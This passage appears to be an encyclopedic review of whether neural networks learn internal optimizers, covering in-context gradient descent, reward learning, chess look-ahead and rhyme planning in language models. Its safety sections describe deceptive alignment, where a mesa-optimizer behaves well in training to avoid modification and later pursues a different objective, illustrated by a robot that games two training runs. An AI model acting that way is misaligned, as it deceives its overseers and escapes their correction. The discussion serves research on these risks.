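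Zheng and colleagues also proved that ordinary gradient descent doesn't always emerge from training. When every sequence starts with a vector of ones, training produces it only if the researchers force the weight matrices to stay diagonal. Without that restriction, the layer learns a different algorithm, which simulations suggested is a form of preconditioned gradient descent. So even for one linear layer that predicts sequences, the algorithm depends on details of the data. Researchers can't easily infer from such results which algorithm, if any, GPT-3's 96 softmax layers learned from web text.

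### A prompt as a change of weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, returned to Dai and colleagues' idea that a prompt acts like a weight change, but without removing the softmax. They considered the small network that follows attention in each transformer block. Let $a$ be the attention output for a token without the prompt and $a_C$ the output with it, and let $W$ be the first weight matrix of the small network. The block gives the same result without the prompt if one adds to $W$:

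$$\Delta W = \frac{W(a_C - a)\,a^T}{\lVert a\rVert^2}$$

This works because multiplying $\Delta W$ by $a$ gives $W(a_C - a)$, exactly the difference the prompt made. For example, suppose $W$ is the single number 4 and the prompt changes the attention output from 2 to 3. The small network then receives 12 instead of 8. Without the prompt, a weight of 6 would also give 12, so the prompt is equivalent to adding 2 to the weight. The matrix $\Delta W$ has rank 1, meaning it is the product of one column and one row of numbers. It is the smallest change that has this effect. Real transformer blocks also need a second correction, because they add the attention output directly to the block's result.

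The equivalent weight changes with each prompt token the model reads. Dherin and colleagues showed that each change can be written as a gradient step, but so can any series of changes, if one chooses for each step a loss whose slope equals the change. They acknowledged this in a revised version of the paper, calling the gradient form an algebraic consequence of adding up the changes. They also noted that their formula applies to any prompt and any weights, including those of a network before training. The formula is therefore an identity and cannot show that a language model has learned to optimize, since an untrained model that learns nothing from its prompt also satisfies it.

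Training can affect the direction of the changes. Dherin and colleagues recovered the known result that, for linear attention with suitable weights, the change is one gradient step on the squared error of the examples. They also trained transformers on linear regression and compared the implied weight changes with those from real fine-tuning on the same examples. Both reduced the error in similar ways and pointed in similar directions. The implied changes shrank towards zero as the prompt grew in networks with attention, but stayed unstable in a recurrent network. These results depend on what the network has learned, but they again come from regression, not text.

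*Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) later extended the identity to language models. The paper derived exact weight changes for several current model designs and tested them on Google's Gemma 3, with 1 billion and 4 billion weights, and on a Falcon model. One prompt asked for a weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot. With the prompt removed and the weights changed, the model assigned nearly the same probabilities to each next token as it had with the prompt, and produced the same text.

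The procedure first runs the model with the full prompt and records the output of every layer, then calculates the weights that reproduce those outputs. It therefore does not show that the model itself turned its prompt into weights. The calculation must also be repeated for each new token, because the required change depends on the token. In the single-number example, a token with an attention output of 1 without the prompt and 3 with it requires a weight change of 8 instead of 2. Goldwaser and colleagues also noted that infinitely many other changes would work. Their experiment confirms the algebra and the precision of the calculation. To test for gradient descent, researchers would have to specify a small model and its in-context loss in advance, and predict the weight change from those.

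Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, applied the analogy to reinforcement learning. They studied prompts that contain a model's earlier answers and their scores, which language models can often use to produce better answers. They proved that attention with particular weights can combine the earlier answers in proportion to their scores, much like REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that makes rewarded outputs more likely. The correspondence is exact only under simplifying conditions and at most approximate for real models, and they measured its strength by experiment. *Context Collapse* (2026) still lists imitating gradient descent as one of several theoretical accounts of in-context learning, alongside averaging over the hypotheses that fit the prompt.

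### Layers with an optimizer built in

In some newer language models, nobody has to infer an in-context optimizer from behavior, because the designers put one there. These models are recurrent networks that replace softmax attention with a matrix $\Phi$ of fast weights, which maps keys to values and changes with each token. In DeltaNet, the change is one gradient step on the squared error for the newest key $k_t$ and value $v_t$, with learning rate $\beta_t$:

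$$\Phi_t = \Phi_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - \Phi_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^T$$

A related design called Titans adds momentum. *MesaNet* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) introduced a layer that finds the $\Phi$ that best fits all the keys and values so far, with older ones counting for less. If $\Phi$ is a single number that starts at 0, the first key is 1, the first value is 2 and the learning rate is 0.25, DeltaNet moves $\Phi$ to 0.5. The MesaNet layer moves it almost to 2, falling short only because of a small penalty on large weights. The layer finds $\Phi$ with a standard iterative solver, which can take more steps on harder sequences.

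The researchers trained MesaNets with 140 million, 440 million and 1 billion weights on ordinary text. At each size, the MesaNet predicted text better on average than DeltaNet, other recurrent designs and a comparable transformer. This shows that fitting a linear model to the context helps predict language as well as the artificial sequences used in 2023, so training could favour something similar in a transformer. But the transformers were better at predicting tokens late in a long text and at recalling specific details from earlier in it, so softmax attention can do some things that even an optimal linear fit to the context cannot.

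## Whether learning in context implies search or goals

Von Oswald and colleagues called their small transformers mesa-optimizers, a term that safety researchers had coined to describe a possible danger. A network that fits a line to the examples in its prompt may not meet Hubinger and colleagues' definition, which requires search and an explicitly represented objective. Even if it does, it may not be dangerous.

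### The 2019 definition applied to in-context gradient descent

The three-layer network from the earlier example, whose prompt contains the pairs (1, 2), (2, 4) and (−1, −2), fits slopes of 1, 1.5 and 1.75 in successive layers, approaching the correct slope of 2. It searches over possible slopes or, more generally, the possible weights of a small model. Hubinger and colleagues allow for this kind of search, since they call ordinary training an optimizer because it searches a space of weights. But a mesa-objective is supposed to select outputs. This network's output is its prediction for the new input, which it computes from the fitted slope without comparing it with other predictions.

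The objective is error on the prompt's examples, and it is debatable whether the network represents this explicitly. The activations contain each target minus the fitted line's prediction, such as 1, 2 and −1 after the first layer, but no layer squares these errors and adds them up. The weights contain only a rule for reducing that sum, which multiplies each error by its input. A different objective would need a different rule. For the pair (2, 4) and a slope of 0, half the squared error has a gradient of −8, while the absolute error has a gradient of −2. The network has no separate part that contains the objective, unlike a training program, where a programmer can replace the loss and leave the rest alone.

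On the other hand, gradient descent never needs the value of the loss. A training program that computed only gradients would change the weights in the same way, and it would be odd not to call it an optimizer. In the discussion of a 2019 post, *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, Matthew Barnett suggested another test, which was to call an objective "explicit" if one could easily extract its content. The single-layer regression network passes this test fairly well, because researchers could match its weights to a known formula, but nobody has extracted such an objective from GPT-3.

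Three steps are also a very short search. The definition sets no minimum, and ordinary training also considers one set of weights at a time, but Hubinger and colleagues do measure the amount of optimization in bits, where each bit halves the space of candidates. Each layer in the example halves the remaining error in the slope, so it contributes about one bit, and the network must stop after three layers. The 2023 post *Clarifying mesa-optimization* argues that a transformer very likely can't run a search of variable length, such as a tree search, in a forward pass. It also points out that an attention layer might technically count as search, because it scans many inputs and gives some of them more weight.

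A network could find the slope without search by using the exact least-squares formula. For an input of 3, it would give the correct answer of 6, which the three-layer network only approaches. This more accurate network would not be an optimizer by the 2019 definition, which concerns internal structure rather than behavior, but there is no obvious reason it would be safer.

The weights preserve the fitting procedure but not the fitted slope, so each new prompt starts again from a slope of zero. The definition doesn't require anything to persist, but deceptive alignment, the most serious risk in Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 paper, requires an objective that extends across weight updates. A deceptively aligned mesa-optimizer performs well in training to avoid modification, then pursues a different objective once the threat has passed. In the paper's example, a robot's mesa-objective is to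 reach corner B of a grid in as many of five runs as possible, but the first two runs are training, which rewards corner A. If the robot heads for B in either training run, training changes its objective to A, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A both times, it can reach B in the other three runs. Nothing in in-context gradient descent favors such a trade, because the in-context loss has no term for later prompts.

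The in-context loss can still diverge from the training objective. Suppose someone mistypes the third pair as (−1, 10). The sum of $y_i x_i$ is now 2 + 8 − 10 = 0, so the slope stays at zero, which is the best fit to the faulty examples. The network predicts 0 when the answer should be 6. Like the maze-solver that had learned to reach red things, it succeeds at an objective that no longer matches the intended one, although the only result here is a bad estimate.

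### Arguments about what the result means for safety

The 2019 paper named two dangers, one of which was unintended optimization. Hubinger and colleagues expected mesa-optimization mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time, and thought that producing it sooner would probably require an artificial setup. The regression experiments were artificial, but the transformers that von Oswald and colleagues later trained only to predict sequences also learned to fit a model to their context. If training can produce one useful algorithm that nobody designed, it could produce others, and we couldn't tell which from a falling loss.

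Demski argued in 2020 that a system that learns on the fly can stray further from its training. Such a system is also harder to test. Testers can learn a good deal about a network that stores a fixed rule by sampling its behavior. But a network that fits a rule to each prompt can double its input after one prompt and multiply it by −7 after another, using the same weights, and developers can examine only a small fraction of the possible prompts. Any procedure that can acquire a new rule from a prompt raises this concern, so evidence of task learning matters even if the mechanism isn't gradient descent.

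The opposing case is that the in-context procedure can lower its loss only by adjusting the small model. The loss depends on a set of numbers already in the prompt, and nothing in the calculation represents actions such as influencing the person who wrote the prompt, obtaining easier examples or preventing a shutdown. A spreadsheet that draws a trend line minimizes the same kind of error, yet it has no plans or preferences about the world and no one expects it to develop them.

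Hubinger and colleagues allowed for this objection in a footnote. They wrote that their real concern was optimization towards a coherent but unsafe objective. They assumed that search would produce coherent objectives, but said it was unclear whether search was necessary or sufficient. In-context gradient descent suggests that it isn't sufficient, at least for objectives about the world. The regression results therefore give little support to fears about hidden goals and more to the concern about run-time learning, since a model can learn something harmful from a prompt without having a goal of its own.

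### Disputes over the term

Barnett argued that the definition was too narrow. Humans are supposed to be the standard example of mesa-optimizers, but Barnett thought that most human decisions involve three or four alternatives at most, that people rely almost entirely on heuristics, and that there is little reason to believe the brain scores the alternatives against an explicit objective. If humans are dangerous without meeting the definition, a neural network could be too.

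Barnett's other example was a network that plays a game with chests and keys. The network learns to go to the nearest key because that is a good way to earn reward in training. It needs no search, since it can follow a wall until a key comes into view and then move towards it. In a new setting, it might keep collecting keys long after they stop being useful. Barnett preferred the term "malign generalization", which covers any system that behaves so badly in new situations that its developers would rather it had failed completely. When a reader asked for a realistic case that did not involve mesa-optimization, Barnett didn't yet have one.

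Shah, who had seen no evidence of search in GPT-3, said in the same discussion that the argument for risk did not depend on the definition. The danger, in Shah's view, was that a system's capabilities might carry over to new situations when its objective did not. By "objective" Shah meant whatever goal best explains the system's behavior, which is what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance. Shah was worried about systems that it makes sense to describe as pursuing a goal, however they work inside, and whose goal differs from the one in training. These fall between systems that generalize badly in some arbitrary way and systems that contain an explicit search algorithm, world model and objective. Shah thought that readers of the 2019 paper tended to worry about explicit search when they should have worried about this broader class.

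One of the paper's authors largely agreed, and was willing to drop the claim that agents are well described as optimizers. For this author, the important claim was that a system's goals can differ from the criterion that selected it. Another participant compared three prisoners: one who thinks only about escape, one who would leave only through an open door, and one who lives normally but plans an escape for an hour a day. The third resembles the second psychologically, but needs nearly the same security as the first. By analogy, a network that searches only occasionally could still be dangerous.

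The choice of definition affects what researchers look for. If every dangerous system had an explicit objective, they could try to find it in the weights and check it. Barnett and Shah both warned that this would fail for a system whose goal was spread across many heuristics. The 2019 definition is also poorly suited to finding dangerous systems. In-context gradient descent comes close to satisfying it despite having no goal in Shah's sense, while Barnett's key-collecting network has such a goal and does not satisfy it.

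*Clarifying mesa-optimization* proposes treating mesa-optimization as a matter of degree. It compares a transformer to a chess grandmaster who has one second to choose a move, too little time to search, and so relies on habits shaped by years of searching. On this view, GPT-2 already did a little mesa-optimization, GPT-3 did more, and no sharp threshold separates a harmless model from a dangerous one. The ability to make long-term plans matters most. Reasoning step by step in text would give a model some of that ability, and writable memory would give it more.

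The post also predicted that networks would use a messy collection of heuristics instead of "clean" algorithms that repeat one simple step, because each layer has its own weights, so repeating a step wastes space. A reader objected that the work on gradient descent in transformers seemed to show such an algorithm. The reply was that this evidence was not very conclusive. That was fair for language models but less so for the small regression networks, whose layers do appear to repeat a similar step. However, those networks had only one kind of problem to solve and could devote every layer to it. The post made the same prediction about networks that play chess, and researchers later tested one such network.

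### Learning from reward in context

An algorithm that learns from rewards is more like an agent than one that fits a line. In *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) produced such an algorithm in a transformer by training it to imitate the process of learning. They ran ordinary reinforcement learning on many separate tasks and recorded the observations, actions and rewards as performance improved. They then trained the transformer to predict each action from the record so far. Since the actions get better over time, the transformer has to predict the improvement as well.

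In a task called Dark Room, the transformer moved around a 9-by-9 grid for 20 steps per episode. Its input included its position but not the location of the rewarded square. With its weights frozen, it explored, found the square and returned to it in later episodes. A harder version required it to find an invisible key and then an invisible door. Fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 combinations of key and door positions had appeared in training, but the transformer's results were nearly optimal. It also needed less experience on a new task than the algorithm it had learned from.

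Laskin and colleagues varied the training data and the context length to find out what this depended on. A transformer trained only on records of expert play mostly failed to explore or improve. The transformer trained on learning records needed a context of two to four episodes to learn a nearly optimal method, which makes sense because a shorter context contains little evidence of improvement. In a bandit test, the better arms were usually odd-numbered during training and even-numbered afterwards. The transformer still adapted nearly as well as UCB, the standard algorithm it had imitated, so it was responding to the rewards and not just repeating what had worked in training.

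This is strong behavioral evidence of reinforcement learning in context. But Laskin and colleagues didn't intervene on the network's activations, and their tests could not distinguish a search over possible actions from a learned rule for responding to rewards. The results also don't establish that the transformer has a goal. It was trained to predict another algorithm's actions, so it may have learned how successful learners behave after a reward without representing reward as something to maximize. And since the training data deliberately included records of learning, the experiment can't show that training on ordinary text would have the same effect.

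Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked inside a model trained on text, the version of Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion weights. They searched for a quantity called the temporal-difference error, which many reinforcement learning algorithms use to update their expectations:

$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

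Here $Q(s,a)$ is the estimated future reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$. The reward just received is $r$, the new situation is $s'$, and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards. Suppose an action with an estimated value of 0.5 brings no immediate reward but leads to a situation whose best action has a value of 1. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, the error is 0.9 − 0.5, or 0.4, so the outcome was better than expected. An algorithm with a learning rate of 0.5 would raise its estimate to 0.7.

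In the main task, Llama chose left or right twice before it received a reward. The prompt instructed it to maximize reward and listed the results of its earlier attempts. Llama did clearly better than chance and often found the best strategy, while the model with 8 billion weights did not improve. Q-learning, an algorithm that uses the temporal-difference error, described Llama's choices better than a version that considered only immediate rewards, and far better than a rule of repeating earlier choices.

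Demircan and colleagues then trained sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a model's activations into simpler features. One feature in layer 34 correlated at 0.58 with the temporal-difference error. Switching it off made Llama perform worse and behave less like a Q-learner. Switching off an unrelated feature in the same layer did not make its choices less like Q-learning. Llama was therefore using the first feature. But the correlation is moderate, and the researchers didn't work out how the network computes the feature.

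This finding comes closest, among those on language models' in-context learning, to a learned reinforcement learning algorithm that nobody trained for. It still falls well short of search over plans, because Q-learning doesn't simulate what might happen next. It picks the action with the highest estimated value, which in this task meant comparing two options. Llama's goal came from the prompt. In another experiment, Llama only had to predict how another agent would move around a grid, and similar features again mattered.

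The researchers also found such features in a task with no rewards. Llama received a random walk through a network of items and had to predict the next item. Switching off a feature that tracked a temporal-difference error reduced Llama's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%. The signal is therefore useful for prediction in general, and its presence doesn't imply that a model values reward.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

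Search is easier to study in chess, where it is clear what thinking ahead involves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the transformer that proposes moves in Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program. The full program also searches through many possible continuations, but they removed that part. The transformer has 15 layers and treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so it is possible to check what information it stores about a particular square.

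The researchers selected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker one did not. In each, the player has one winning move, the opponent replies and the player moves again. If the network looks ahead, the square where that second move lands should affect its choice of the first. To test this, the researchers ran the network on a slightly altered position and copied the activations for a single square from that run into a run on the original position, a technique called activation patching.

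Patching the square of the player's later move in a middle layer greatly reduced the network's preference for the right first move. The average effect would lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Even the most influential square not involved in the change or in either of the player's moves had less than a third of this effect on the log-odds. The researchers also found an attention head that often carries information from the square of the later move to the square of the first. Setting one of its attention values to zero would lower a probability of 50% to 18% or less in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A simple probe could predict the player's later move from the activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

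These interventions show that the network computes a future move and uses it to choose the present one. Jenner and colleagues called this look-ahead rather than search because they had followed a single line of play and had not tested whether the network compared several. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead, depending strongly on the position, and reported evidence that it considers more than one sequence. That is closer to search, but the network could consider several sequences without scoring them and choosing the best.

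Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that look-ahead does not always determine the chess network's move. They converted the activations at every layer into move probabilities. In many puzzles, a middle layer favored the winning move but the final output did not, even when that move led to checkmate. The look-ahead mechanism was working normally, but later layers overrode it in favor of safer moves. Of the puzzles the network lost in this way, 57% required a sacrifice, compared with 26% of those it solved. When the researchers shifted the activations away from safe play, the network recovered the right move in 71.7% of the cases they studied.

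This matters for the 2019 definition because the network also estimates the chance of winning from any position. In 97% of the puzzles with an overridden solution, it gave a higher estimate for the position after the winning move than for the one after the move it chose. A system that searched for the move with the highest estimate would have played differently. Look-ahead seems to be one of several influences on the network's moves, much as *Clarifying mesa-optimization* had predicted.

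The chess results are also weak evidence about whether search arises when training doesn't encourage it. Leela's developers trained the network to reproduce the choices of a search program, which strongly encouraged it to approximate search. Text also contains the products of human planning, but in a much less concentrated form.

### Planned rhymes

In the 2020 argument over whether prediction rewards look-ahead, John Maxwell used a rhyming poem as an example. Researchers at Anthropic tested a similar case in 2025 with the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have written most of the line before looking for a rhyme, or had "rabbit" ready from the start.

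The researchers broke the activations down into features and found ones for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model often wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead, which changed the middle of the line as well as its last word. They could also make the model end the line with an unrelated word, such as "green", by inserting a feature for it. This worked 70% of the time across 25 poems. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, perhaps because their method missed some or because the model didn't always plan.

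Their method was resource-intensive, and they applied it to a single private model. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) used a simpler method on 23 openly available models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. They averaged a model's activations at the end of lines that rhymed with one sound, did the same for another sound, and subtracted one average from the other. Adding this difference at a single token steers the model from one rhyme to the other. For example, after a line ending in "wing", one model wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

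To check that steering did more than replace the last word, they removed the first line and the final word of the second, then asked the model to complete what was left. It produced the planned rhyme more often than chance would predict, so the earlier words had made that rhyme more likely. The effect was about as strong for steered lines and their new rhymes. The method also worked with questions whose answers were nouns. Steering the model from an answer like "eye" to one like "heart" made it more likely to write "a" and less likely to write "an" before the noun. Readers in 2020 lacked this test, which shows that the expected noun influences the article.

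Both studies demonstrate look-ahead through intervention, which can reasonably be called planning, but neither demonstrates search. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active together, so the model had more than one candidate, but nobody has shown that it drafted a line for each and compared the results. In one of the models that Maar and colleagues studied most closely, two attention heads produced much of the look-ahead by copying information about the rhyme to later positions. Those heads contributed little when the model answered questions, and other parts mattered more. This looks more like separate mechanisms for separate tasks than a general planner.

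The rhyme is also not a goal in the sense that worried safety researchers. Maar and colleagues use the term "goal token", but it refers to a word a few tokens away. They also found planning in base models, which are trained only to predict text. This training does not reward a model for making a worse prediction now so that a later one is easier. The model anticipates the rhyme because doing so helps it predict the words in between.

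### Language-model agents

None of these experiments shows that today's language-model agents pursue tasks because of in-context learning. Later training and the surrounding software are more obvious explanations. Developers use reinforcement learning to reward models for completing tasks. The software calls the model repeatedly, keeping the instructions in its context and adding the results of each action, so the aim persists as text. The closest evidence on later training is from Maar and colleagues, who found that models did better on their measures of planning after being trained to follow instructions, but they tested only rhymes and short answers. In-context learning probably helps an agent adjust to what it finds along the way, as it helped Llama adjust to rewards, but Llama's aim was also written into its prompt.
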